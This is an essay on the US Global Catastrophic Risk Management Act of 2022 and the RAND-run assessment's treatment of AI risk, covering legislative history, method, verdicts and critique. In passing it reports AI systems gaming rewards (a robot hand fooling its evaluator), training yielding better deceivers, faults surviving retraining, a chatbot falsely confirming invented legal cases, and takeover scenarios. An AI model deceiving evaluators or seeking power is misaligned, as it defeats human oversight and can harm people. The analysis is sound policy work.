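# The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 and Its Assessment of AI

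## What does the act require, and who argued for it?

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 is a US federal law on disasters large enough to set back civilization or end humanity. It directs the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risk of such disasters, report to Congress, and plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe. DHS is a cabinet department whose responsibilities include border security, infrastructure protection and disaster response. FEMA, an agency within DHS, coordinates federal help when a disaster overwhelms state and local governments. The Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center (HSOAC), a federally funded research center that the nonprofit RAND runs for DHS, carried out the first assessment. RAND published it in October 2024, with a chapter on artificial intelligence (AI).

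The act is a small part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2023, Public Law 117-263. It fills sections 7301 to 7309, and most of it is now codified at 6 U.S.C. 821 to 825. The NDAA is the yearly law that sets US defense policy. President Biden signed the 2023 act on 23 December 2022, and the White House notice (2022) lists the State Department, DHS and the Coast Guard among the bodies it covers besides the military. Sponsors of smaller bills like to attach them to the NDAA because it reliably passes. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* counted 62 consecutive years of agreement on one. The catastrophic risk bill needed this route because it had cleared a Senate committee but never reached a floor vote of its own, and its lead sponsor was about to retire.

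### Definitions, and where AI fits

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Many philosophers use the term more broadly, to include a collapse that people survive but civilization never recovers from. Under the act, such a collapse counts as a global catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

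A "catastrophic incident" is much smaller in scale. It is any natural or man-made disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage, evacuations or disruption "in an area", so a very bad hurricane could qualify. The distinction matters because the assessment must address global risks, while the planning duties address catastrophic incidents.

The act never names AI. Its examples of global catastrophic and existential threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". AI falls under that last category, which is broad. "Intentional" would cover a person who uses an AI system to design a pathogen, and "accidental" would cover a system that escapes its developers' control. "Development" includes harm that occurs before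 a product reaches the public. The act lets the Secretary of Homeland Security decide which technologies deserve attention.

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's report on the bill, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), describes AI risk more narrowly than the statute does. Its only sentence on AI mentions a potential emerging risk from technologies such as AI "being abused", and cites a 2021 survey of catastrophic risks by the Global Challenges Foundation. "Abused" implies a human wrongdoer, which the statutory phrase does not. The statute binds DHS, so an assessment that covered only misuse of AI would leave out part of what Congress enacted.

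### The duties in order

The Secretary and the FEMA Administrator must first coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They work with senior designees from across the government, including the national security adviser, the White House science office, the departments of State, Energy, Defense and Health and Human Services, the Federal Bureau of Investigation, NASA and the National Science Foundation. They can also include anyone else they think appropriate.

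A report to Congress follows. The first was due by 23 December 2023, with another every ten years after that, so the second falls due in December 2033. It goes to four committees: Homeland Security and Armed Services in the Senate, Transportation and Armed Services in the House. Under the U.S. Code, each report must include:

1. expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences;
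2. expert-informed analyses of the most concerning threats, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences for each "where reasonably feasible and credible", and the uncertainties;
3. a comprehensive list of potential threats, even very unlikely ones;
4. technical assessments and lay explanations of the risks and what drives them;
5. an explanation of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and how research, money or new powers might help;
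6. a forecast of whether and why the risk is likely to rise or fall significantly in the next 10 years, in words and in numbers;
7. proposals for better assessment in future;
8. recommendations for legislation to support that assessment;
9. anything else the Secretary deems appropriate, in coordination with the Administrator and the other agencies.

The first two items fit together awkwardly. The report may omit the estimate for a single threat, such as a supervolcano or AI, if no credible number is available, but this exception does not cover the cumulative estimate. A total that omits threats nobody can quantify is too low by an unknown amount. The Secretary could instead ask experts directly for an overall probability, without building it up threat by threat, which the words "expert estimates" seem to allow. The fifth item requires the Secretary to explain the limitations of the methods.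 If the report gave no cumulative figure but explained why, it would arguably meet the fifth requirement but not the first.

While preparing the report, the Secretary must regularly consult experts on the hazards that the definition gives as examples, including emerging technologies, and share what they say with the other agencies.

The act also requires the Secretary to add a catastrophic incident annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan, the standing plans for how federal agencies work together before, during and after disasters. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs, which the act lists as food, water, shelter, basic communications, sanitation and health services, and public safety. The strategy must also describe public alerts in periods of heightened threat, steps to increase domestic supplies of critical goods, relief agreements with allies,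 and ways to promote "non-reliance on government relief".

What sets the annex apart from ordinary disaster planning is its assumptions. American disaster response normally starts locally, with states asking for federal help when they run short and the military lending transport and labor. Planners for the annex must assume that:

- several levels of critical infrastructure are down or destroyed, possibly including transportation, communications, energy, health care and water;
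- state, local, tribal and territorial governments are hit equally hard or are largely inoperable;
- the emergency exceeds what those governments can handle under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster relief law;
- the military is fighting a war or a cyber conflict, or for some other reason cannot help much.

A regional hurricane plan would not pass this test, even though a hurricane can satisfy the definition of a catastrophic incident.

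Within a year of the annex's addition, the FEMA Administrator must lead a national exercise to test the strategy. Within a year of the exercise, the Secretary must send Congress a follow-up report that explains how officials developed the strategy and reviews the exercise. The Secretary must also recommend actions and any extra legal powers needed to carry out the strategy. This sequence is weak at its start because the act sets no date for adding the annex, and the deadlines for the exercise and the report don't begin until someone adds it.

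The act also limits what DHS can do with its findings. It gives the Secretary no new authority "except to coordinate and facilitate the development of the assessments and reports". Under the act alone, the Secretary cannot order the Department of Energy to change a program or make an AI company hand over test results. Another clause preserves the FEMA Administrator's existing powers over civilian emergencies. The act authorizes no money for the work and sets no penalty for missed deadlines. It calls for recommendations on better assessment and response, but does not require any agency to make a catastrophe less likely. That omission matters little for volcanoes, since nobody can stop an eruption, but governments might be able to reduce the risks of engineered pandemics and AI at the source.

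### From S. 4488 to the enacted text

Senators Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, introduced S. 4488 on 23 June 2022. They were the ranking member and the chairman of the committee that would consider it. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) put the President in charge. Within 90 days, the President was to set up an interagency committee co-chaired by a presidential representative and a senior FEMA official. Besides the risk assessment, the President was to send Congress a report on whether plans for the continuity of government, meaning the arrangements for keeping essential federal functions going in an emergency, would survive a global catastrophe. That report was to include a budget proposal.

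On 3 August the committee replaced this text with a substitute from Portman and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and approved the bill by voice vote. The substitute, which the U.S. Senate printed in December alongside the original, kept the presidential committee, expanded the continuity report, and required the risk assessment to be repeated every ten years. But it moved the civilian strategy, originally separate and due within a year, into the annex with no due date, and dropped a separate implementation plan.

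The larger cuts came when the act was added to the defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Congressional Record (2022) shows that Senator Jack Reed filed an NDAA amendment on behalf of Peters and Portman on 11 October. The amendment omitted both the presidential committee and the continuity report. The enacted text, which was part of a different NDAA bill, contained further cuts.

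| | June bill | August substitute | October amendment | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the assessment | President, with interagency committee | President, with interagency committee | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary and FEMA Administrator |
| Repeat assessments | None | Every 10 years | Every 10 years | Every 10 years |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |
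| Review of intelligence and early warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Continuity-of-government report | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for civilian strategy | 1 year | None | None | None |
| Assessment must be unclassified (classified annex allowed) | Yes | Yes | No rule | No rule |
| Director of National Intelligence on agency list | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Federal Reserve chair on agency list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

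The August substitute added the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Army Corps of Engineers and the US Agency for International Development to the list, and the October amendment added the Secretary of Transportation. The same stage of revision that removed the Federal Reserve chair from the list also removed the financial sector from the annex's assumptions. Until October, the definition of global catastrophic risk included events that would "destroy" civilization. The final text omits that word, which probably changes little, since anything that destroys civilization also harms it.

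Moving the work from the White House to DHS probably mattered most. A presidential committee can demand other departments' time in a way that a single cabinet secretary with no new authority cannot. Dropping the Director of National Intelligence and the intelligence review also removed the part of the exercise closest to early warning. The texts give no reasons for these changes, and descriptions of the legislation were slow to reflect them. The Senate committee's written report, dated 13 December, still describes the presidential committee because it accompanied the August version. But ExecutiveGov's *Sen. Rob Portman Details Homeland Security Provisions in FY23 NDAA* covers Portman's priorities in the defense bill itself, and it also lists a measure to establish an interagency committee, which the law does not contain.

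The stand-alone bills went no further. The last Senate action was on 13 December, according to ProPublica's bill-tracking page *S.4488*. Representative Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, had introduced a House companion on 28 July, and ProPublica's *H.R.8574* lists no action after the bill was referred to a subcommittee the next day.

### The case for the bill

The sponsors based their case mainly on COVID-19. In *Portman, Peters Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release on the committee vote, Portman said the pandemic had exposed deadly risks for which the country was not prepared. Peters said the country needed a plan to recover from threats that are hard to foresee. The release listed "AI systems gone awry" first among unlikely catastrophes, ahead of new diseases and biotechnology accidents,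 and Portman mentioned "runaway uses" of AI. Peters's earlier announcement, the committee's *Peters Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Ensure Federal Government is Prepared*, mentioned only AI "being abused", so the sponsors' side raised both malfunction and misuse at one time or another. Both releases also promised that the bill would help counter the risk from abuse of AI, which overstated what the bill would do, since it ordered studies and response plans.

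The October amendment did mention AI, but outside the catastrophic risk provisions. The same package of homeland security and government measures contained an Advancing American AI Act, with provisions for agencies to list their uses of AI and to pilot new ones quickly. Congress was treating AI there as a tool for government.

In August 2022, two former members of the House, Brad Carson and Mike Rogers, urged Congress to pass the bill that year in *Ignoring global catastrophic risk threatens American national security*, an opinion article for the defense news site Breaking Defense. Carson had been Under Secretary of the Army, and Rogers had chaired the House intelligence committee. Their main complaint was that the government's work on catastrophic risks was fragmented. The health department prepares for pandemics, NASA tracks asteroids, the State Department works on arms control and the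 Pentagon studies emerging technologies, but nobody had ever assessed these dangers together. They wanted a government-wide assessment, which officials would then use to test continuity-of-government plans, the country's "last line of defense" in their words. The law kept the assessment but dropped the testing. AI appears in the article once, as "runaway AI" in a quotation from the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040*.

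The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organization that grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project, argued for the bill partly on the basis of cost. FAS's *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* compared the more than $16 trillion that COVID-19 had cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House thought it needed to help prevent the next pandemic. The comparison supports spending on prevention, which the bill did not provide for. FAS's second argument, which supports the bill better, was that a government should study technologies before it knows what they can do, because nuclear weapons had nearly destroyed humanity within little more than two decades of Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb. FAS wanted a task force whose plans officials would regularly update and test. On AI, it gave two brief examples, both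 of misuse: dictators using machine learning to harm people in other countries, and bioterrorists using an algorithm meant for finding cures to search for viruses that evade them.

At least one organization, the Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk, lobbied on the bill. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Action Fund on Technology & Emerging Risk* lists the Senate and House versions as the bills mentioned in the group's filings but does not give its position on them. One of its lobbyists, Andy Keiser, had been Rogers's chief of staff in Congress. Another, Natalie Enclade, had run FEMA's work on individual and community preparedness and had been detailed to the Senate committee that handled the bill. Such connections are common in Washington, and they do not show that the fund was involved in the Breaking Defense article. Global Shield, an advocacy group that has since taken up the act, launched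 only after the law passed.

Opposition to the act is less well documented. The committee used a voice vote, so there is no count of members who opposed the act at that stage. The NDAA passed the House by 350 to 80 and the Senate by 83 to 11, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Heritage Defense Policy Experts Applaud Passage of NDAA*, but those votes covered the whole package, worth about $858 billion, and don't show how members viewed the act's nine sections. FAS expected some critics to call the task force unnecessary bureaucracy, and answered only that the stakes were too high to take chances. The Heritage Foundation's *The Final Version of the FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* urged lawmakers to keep issues unrelated to warfighting out of defense bills. It did not single out the act, though the same objection would clearly apply to a plan for feeding civilians after a supervolcano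 eruption.

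## How did the assessment judge the risk from AI?

FEMA and DHS's research arm, the Science and Technology Directorate, asked HSOAC to carry out the assessment. Henry Willis and Anu Narayanan led a team of 19 authors, with one to three people responsible for each threat. Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop handled AI. RAND announced the result in a newsletter item, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024.

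Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) describe *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* as research to inform FEMA's response to the act, and add that it does not necessarily reflect official DHS opinion or policy. Its judgment on AI is therefore RAND's, not an official government position. Their list of tasks follows the act closely but omits the cumulative estimate of risk over the next 30 years that the act asks for.

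### Scope and method

The assessment covers six threats: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, severe pandemics, and supervolcanoes. The act refers to "emerging technologies", which the assessment narrows to AI and synthetic biology, with synthetic biology covered in the pandemics chapter. Some passages wrongly imply that the act itself names AI.

The evidence came from published, unclassified work. On 11 September 2023 the team searched research databases for English-language studies published since January 2013, combining terms for each threat with terms for risk assessment and global catastrophe. In the main collection of Web of Science, a large index of academic journals, 47,532 records matched the terms for AI threats, but only 88 remained once the team added the other terms and the date limits. The same filter left 251 records on climate change,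 178 on asteroids and 114 on nuclear war. The team also searched preprints and government websites. The AI chapter cites some later documents, such as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, but it mostly reflects research published by the fall of 2023.

Each chapter considers four kinds of consequence:

- mortality, to the nearest order of magnitude;
- ecosystem instability, meaning disruption of the natural systems that people depend on;
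- societal instability, meaning disruption of economies and governments;
- reduced human capability, a category adapted from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which covers such things as bodily health and control over one's environment.

The assessment considered more than deaths because an event that kills few people but brings government and civil society to a halt could still be a catastrophe. It also counted slow harms, giving the example of AI, which could in principle lead to collapse through its gradual integration into critical infrastructure, without any single disaster. Both choices widen the range of AI outcomes that could qualify as catastrophic.

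The chapters address the same questions about causes, consequences, uncertainty, timing, change over the next decade and possible countermeasures. They give probability less attention than readers might expect, and Willis and colleagues give two reasons for this. The first is a lack of evidence. Supereruptions have happened, though rarely and long ago, while AI has never caused a global catastrophe. Analysts often poll experts when data are missing, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably fall short for risks so new or so poorly understood, and they would have low confidence in a probability from any source.

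Analysts often multiply probability by consequence to rank different risks on one scale. The authors' second reason is that the risks from an asteroid, a government's decision to go to war and a new technology arise from such different processes that a common number would hide more than it revealed.

The assessment traced how each catastrophe could unfold, from cause to harm, an approach researchers call a storyline. A storyline shows which links in the chain analysts understand and where someone could break it. It cannot show how likely the whole chain is, which makes it less useful to an official deciding how much to spend on AI rather than on pandemics. The assessment did give likelihoods where it judged the evidence good enough, and the act allows it to be selective in this way for individual threats.

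### How AI could contribute to a catastrophe

Unlike an asteroid or a supervolcano, AI has no physical effect of its own, so the assessment treats it mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire". These are mostly dangers that already depend on human decisions, which algorithms can influence or take over. AI could amplify them if a malicious person used it to cause a catastrophe, or if an AI system with influence over something critical acted against human goals. The assessment covers both misuse and accidents, as the act requires.

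The assessment describes five overlapping factors that contribute to the risk from AI. The most familiar is that AI can supply useful information or material to malicious actors. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, one campaign used AI to create a fake video in which the opposing candidate explained how a market for human organs would work. For more dangerous projects, such as building a weapon, the assessment notes that information from AI helps only if people cannot get it elsewhere and the lack of it is the main thing stopping them.

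A specification failure occurs when developers train a system to maximize a score that does not fully capture what they want. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A human watched through a camera and rewarded the system whenever the hand seemed to have succeeded. The system learned to hover the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp and earned the reward. Training for honesty has the same problem, because an evaluator can punish only the lies it detects, so the training may produce a system that is better at deceiving people.

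Robustness failures happen when a system receives inputs unlike its training data. One study of facial-analysis software found error rates of up to about one in three for darker-skinned women, compared with less than 1 percent for lighter-skinned men. Such gaps can arise when the training data include too few people from some groups. Adversarial attacks exploit similar weaknesses on purpose. In one case, researchers put stickers on a stop sign, and an autonomous vehicle's vision system failed to recognize it.

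The last factor is that errors can be hard to detect and correct. A lawyer filed a court brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. He had reportedly asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that they were. Even when people find an error, they may not know what caused it, because the systems' inner workings are opaque. Retraining is slow and expensive, and some research suggests that it can hide a fault without removing it.

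None of these examples comes close to a global catastrophe, but they are good evidence that such failures occur. The rest of the chapter is about what would happen if they occurred where the stakes are much higher.

### From a false alarm to nuclear war

The assessment develops nuclear war in more detail than any other pathway. In the simplest version, which it considers the least likely, a badly designed AI system in nuclear command and control causes a detonation that no human intended. It considers inadvertent escalation much more likely, where a human still gives the order but acts on false information.

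Most of the steps in the following scenario come from the assessment's AI and nuclear chapters. A military adopts an AI system that interprets satellite and radar data and advises commanders on whether an attack is under way. The system reports a strike that is not happening. An attacker may have tampered with it, or it may have a specification failure, for instance because its developers penalized missed attacks heavily and false alarms only lightly. The commanders cannot see how the system reached its conclusion. They may also be prone to automation complacency, a well-studied tendency to rely on a computer's output instead of looking for independent evidence.

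Leaders have little time to check whether a warning of a missile attack is real. The first missile would probably hit within tens of minutes of being detected, and several nuclear states can launch some of their forces within minutes of an order. If a leader retaliated against a false alarm, the other country would then be under a real attack and could fire back. Cold War models often showed that an all-out exchange between the superpowers would promptly kill hundreds of millions of people. Smoke from burning cities could then cool the planet and damage harvests far from the fighting, though the assessment judged human extinction unlikely with any existing arsenal.

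The storyline method is useful here. Scientists understand the direct effects of nuclear weapons well, but nobody knows how often such a system would raise a false alarm or how often a leader would believe one. Officials can see without those numbers that an independent source of warning would help and that a human should keep real control over the decision. The authors call nuclear security one of the most important areas for human control.

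AI could also encourage deliberate nuclear use. A government might think its sensors and AI could find all of an enemy's nuclear forces, and start a war wrongly believing that it could destroy them in a first strike. AI could do harm even without being part of a nuclear system, by helping intruders compromise command and control or by making military deception so effective that rivals stop trusting one another and build more weapons.

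### The other pathways

For pandemics, the concern is that AI could help someone design or obtain a dangerous agent. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described how they had changed a drug-discovery model's objective to reward toxicity and used it to generate candidate molecules for chemical weapons. Urbina said that anyone who could code and build machine learning models could repeat the work with free tools. This is only indirect evidence about pandemics, since a nerve agent does not spread from person to person. In a separate study, a language model proposed a cover story for acquiring a pandemic agent. The main reservation is that knowledge is not enough, because an attacker would still need the equipment and skill to make the agent.

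AI could also contribute to an environmental catastrophe through more ordinary decisions. An AI system that maximizes farm output might speed up deforestation if its objective gives no value to forests. AI's energy use also produces emissions. By one estimate, training a single model emitted about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly what an average person emits in 55 years. But AI could also help people make better environmental decisions. The chapter concludes that AI is about as likely to be used in ways that cause a global environmental catastrophe as humans are to cause one anyway, "which seems high as it is". This comparison is the closest the chapter comes to giving its own estimate of likelihood, and it provides little information about how much AI adds to the risk.

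As an example of the risk to institutions and infrastructure, the assessment cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of a fault in new trading software. AI failures in finance could be faster and larger. Attackers could also cause blackouts by sending fake discount notices that lead customers to use more electricity at peak times. AI could make it easier to manipulate voters and divide populations. According to the assessment, whether any of this became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems were than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

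The final pathway is human disempowerment, in which people lose control to AI systems. The assessment summarizes the argument fairly. AI might become far more capable than people, by design or by improving itself. It might have goals that conflict with human ones and seek power and resources to pursue them, and people might be unable to understand or resist what it did. But the assessment finds no clear answer to how such a system would cause a catastrophe. It describes these scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles", without an empirical basis.

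### The verdicts

Willis and colleagues reach four main conclusions about AI:

1. The likelihood of a catastrophe that AI enables is "deeply uncertain" and depends on human decisions about safety and use, among other factors.
2. "Little empirical evidence exists" for assessing either likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modeling exists to make up for it.
3. There is "simply inadequate evidence" that what AI adds to existing dangers would lead to global catastrophic risks within the period of the study.
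4. There is "no compelling evidence" that an AI takeover could occur in the next 30 years. Over a longer period, such as a century, the likelihood is unknowable.

In the assessment, "deeply uncertain" is a technical term meaning that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. According to the assessment, AI meets this description partly because the dangers it amplifies are deeply uncertain themselves. For example, there is no credible probability for nuclear war, so there can be none for the extra risk of nuclear war that AI creates.

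The third and fourth conclusions are about the evidence and do not mean that the risk is low. In its chapter on method, the assessment warns that low confidence in an estimate does not mean low probability. Likewise, a lack of evidence for a takeover leaves its probability uncertain. The footnote on the takeover verdict cites two works, one on AI consciousness and one on whether the apparently sudden new abilities of language models are a mirage.

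The summary tables show how unusual AI is among the six threats.

| Threat | Likelihood | Evidence | Risk in the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain, no figure | Little empirical evidence or rigorous modeling | Increasing |
| Asteroids and comets | Object about 3,000 m wide: once in about 10 million years | Geologic record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
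| Supervolcanoes | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in about 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past supereruptions, gaps on timing and global effects | Unlikely to change |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less predictable | Increasing |
| Climate change | Warming above 4°C: less than 1% | Good near-term temperature forecasts, more uncertainty later | Increasing |
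| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for engineered ones | Increasing |

The two natural hazards have usable figures, which imply that over the act's 30-year period, the chance of a supereruption is about 0.2 percent and the chance of an impact by one of the largest asteroids is about 3 in a million.

Nuclear war is a closer comparison with AI, since both depend on human choices that nobody can predict reliably. The assessment gives a range of negligible to over 80 percent for nuclear war, even though that hardly narrows anything down. It also cites expert surveys on AI but leaves their results out of AI's row. The two risks differ more in the evidence about their consequences. Governments have used nuclear weapons in war and tested them many times, so scientists know what the weapons do, but no similar record exists for an AI catastrophe.

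The assessment's table lists the risk from AI as increasing because the technology is advancing, but according to the summary, uncertainties make it hard to judge the size of any change with confidence. The act calls for both a qualitative and a quantitative forecast of this change, and the assessment gives only a qualitative one for AI.

### Countermeasures and recommendations

Each chapter sorts possible countermeasures by the point at which they would act. For AI the options are as follows.

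| Aim | Options for AI |
|---|---|
| Reduce the likelihood of occurrence | Develop safe, secure and trustworthy systems; pause AI development until safety protocols exist |
| Disrupt the mechanisms that lead to risk | Assess risk in each context of use; keep human oversight in high-risk areas; monitor performance after release; keep the ability to modify or withdraw systems |
| Reduce the severity of effects | None listed |
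| Enhance response and recovery | "Not applicable" |

Strikingly for research that DHS paid for, the assessment lists a pause on training more powerful AI systems as an option. A pause would give safety work time to catch up. The assessment presents this as a view that many people hold, and cites an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It does not endorse a pause or include one in its recommendations.

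The assessment mostly discusses less drastic measures. It mentions the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework and proposals to control who can obtain the specialized computer chips that large AI systems need. It also notes as an obstacle that a company has little reason to be careful when it profits from an AI system and others suffer from the system's mistakes, as when a faulty risk score keeps a prisoner in jail too long.

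The "not applicable" entry matters most for the act, because much of the act is about response. AI is the only one of the six threats for which the assessment gives no options for response and recovery. According to the assessment, AI could lead to catastrophe through so many undefined pathways that reviewing ways to recover would be impractical. However, it recommends stockpiles of food and medical supplies for nuclear war, which would be just as useful if an AI system had helped to start the war.

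The assessment ends with five recommendations for the United States and other countries, three of which bear directly on AI. One is a coordinated, federally funded research program to reduce uncertainty and find better ways to manage the risks. According to the assessment, research on AI safety and security could guide both regulation and development. Another recommendation is wider international cooperation, which the assessment describes as relevant to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of mental tasks.

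The third deals with uncertainty that will never go away. For threats such as AI, extreme climate change and deliberate pandemics, planners should imagine many plausible futures, test strategies against all of them through exercises and games, and prefer a strategy that works tolerably in most of them to one that is ideal for a single forecast. They should expect to revise the strategy as they learn more.

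The assessment also recommends that governments develop plans and strategies when "adequate evidence" supports the risk assessment, and gives smaller asteroids and the regional effects of volcanic eruptions as examples. This recommendation leaves out AI because, by the assessment's own account, the evidence on AI does not meet that standard.

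## Does the assessment's judgement on AI hold up?

The assessment's decision not to give a single probability for an AI catastrophe holds up fairly well. Its finding on takeover within 30 years is much weaker, because it relies on two citations that are barely relevant to it. So is its decision to treat response and recovery as inapplicable to AI, which conflicts with other parts of the assessment. Events since 2024 have made much of the chapter's account of what AI systems can do out of date, but its central point that nobody has shown a complete path from those abilities to a global catastrophe still holds.

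### Measured against the law

The act calls for expert estimates of cumulative risk over 30 years, and the assessment contains none. Willis and colleagues defend the omission on the grounds that little evidence exists, which is a good reason not to give a single precise figure. Supervolcanoes and very large asteroids, the two threats with usable numbers, would contribute only about 0.2 percent to a 30-year total. Almost all the rest would come from threats that depend on human choices, for which estimates vary widely. The mathematician Martin Hellman puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at about 1 percent a year, which implies about 26 percent over 30 years. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 at 0.83 percent. Adding a guess about AI to either number would not make the total more reliable.

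But the statute calls for experts' estimates and doesn't require the experts to agree. Suitable estimates already existed. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, and *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. The median expert gave a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. The tournament's horizon is longer than the act's, but Willis and colleagues cite the same study in their nuclear chapter. They could have reported its totals with a warning about the quality of the estimates, which would at least have shown Congress how much informed people disagree.

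Assessors can also estimate a risk roughly, without giving a precise number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use for nuclear reactors and spacecraft. Assessors trace the pathways to harm, record their assumptions and place each risk in a rough band of likelihood and severity. The paper appeared after the assessment, and its method cannot supply missing data, but it would have let readers see which assumptions an estimate depends on and dispute them.

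The missing list of threats is harder to excuse, because a list needs no probabilities. The act calls for a comprehensive one that includes very unlikely threats. Willis and colleagues write that the act "narrowly identified" the six threats they cover, but the statute lists its hazards as examples. Their chapter on method uses a severe solar storm to illustrate risk management, with options such as stockpiling high-voltage transformers, yet they do not assess solar storms.

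Neither gap puts RAND in breach of the act, because the duty to report belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The Secretary was free to add what the researchers left out.

### Tensions within the assessment

The trends table lists the risk from AI as increasing over the next decade, and the AI chapter's overview table lists it as continuing to grow. Yet the text beside the trends table lists only nuclear war, climate change and pandemics as increasing. It treats AI separately because the uncertainties make it "difficult to determine anticipated changes in risk with any confidence". A later passage best reconciles these statements by saying that the trend is upward but its pace and limits are deeply uncertain. That position is coherent, but the tables show only the upward trend.

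A second conflict is more serious. The AI chapter says AI use is about as likely to cause a global environmental catastrophe as human activity already is, and describes that likelihood as high. Three pages earlier, it finds inadequate evidence that AI's effect on existing dangers would lead to global catastrophic risks within the study's period. Both statements could be true if AI added little to a catastrophe that was likely anyway, but the chapter gives no evidence for that.

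The finding of "no compelling evidence" that a takeover could occur within 30 years has one footnote, which cites two works. One is Mariana Lenharo's *AI Consciousness*, a news article about scientists' calls for research into whether AI systems could be conscious. Consciousness has little to do with the likelihood of a takeover, because a system could pursue a harmful goal and resist correction without having any experiences.

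The other work, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, is closer to the subject. Researchers had reported that language models suddenly acquire new abilities as they get larger. Schaeffer and his co-authors argued that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must get all five digits of a sum right to earn any credit. It will score about 3 percent if it gets each digit right half the time and about 59 percent if it gets each digit right 90 percent of the time, so steady improvement on single digits looks like a sudden leap in arithmetic.

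That finding gives some reassurance about unpredictable jumps in what models can do, but it doesn't imply a limit on their abilities, which could still grow a great deal over 30 years of steady progress. The assessment also calls the likelihood of a takeover over a century unknowable, because nobody can predict how technology will evolve over that long. The same problem applies to 30 years, though less severely.

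It is harder to judge whether Willis and colleagues treat missing evidence as a sign of low probability. Missing evidence suggests an event is less likely only if evidence would probably have appeared by now if the event were coming. Early signs of a possible AI takeover might include systems that deceive their evaluators or keep hidden faults through retraining. The chapter cites research on both, then describes takeover scenarios as thought exercises. Willis and colleagues do warn against reading low confidence as low probability, and they want planners to test strategies against AI scenarios. But they also advise developing plans where the evidence is adequate, which could in practice lead planners to neglect AI as much as if they thought an AI catastrophe unlikely.

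### Does response need a known cause?

Willis and colleagues leave out response and recovery for AI because the pathways to an AI catastrophe are undefined, but the planning assumptions in the act's catastrophic incident annex apply whatever the cause. For example, people need water after a long blackout whether a hacker, an AI system or a solar storm caused it.

The assessment's final chapter supports this view. It finds that work on societal resilience, government capacity and civil defense would help with "many—possibly all" of the global catastrophic risks. The best defense of the AI chapter is that it was meant to cover only measures specific to AI, and that general preparation belongs elsewhere. If so, "none specific to AI" would have been more accurate than "not applicable".

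A stronger reason for caution is that some AI harms might never present a clear point at which to start an emergency plan. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the assessment, told a RAND panel in March 2024 that AI might be a "slow-moving catastrophe" that gradually weakens institutions and people's control over their lives. Stockpiled food would do little about that. Ordinary recovery plans might also fail against a hostile AI system that could interfere with them. These are reasons for planners to expect less from the annex, but it would still be useful in many sudden disasters.

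Some later policy work starts with preparations that make sense under many scenarios. In January 2026, FAS (2026) brought together members of Congress and experts, including some from RAND, to discuss "no-regrets" steps against AI misuse, proliferation and loss of control. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be core parts of national AI strategy.

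### What forecasters expect

The AI chapter cites three surveys of machine learning researchers on the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity. The figures are the median probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" effect, such as human extinction.

| Survey | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 2% |
| 2022 | 559 | 5% |

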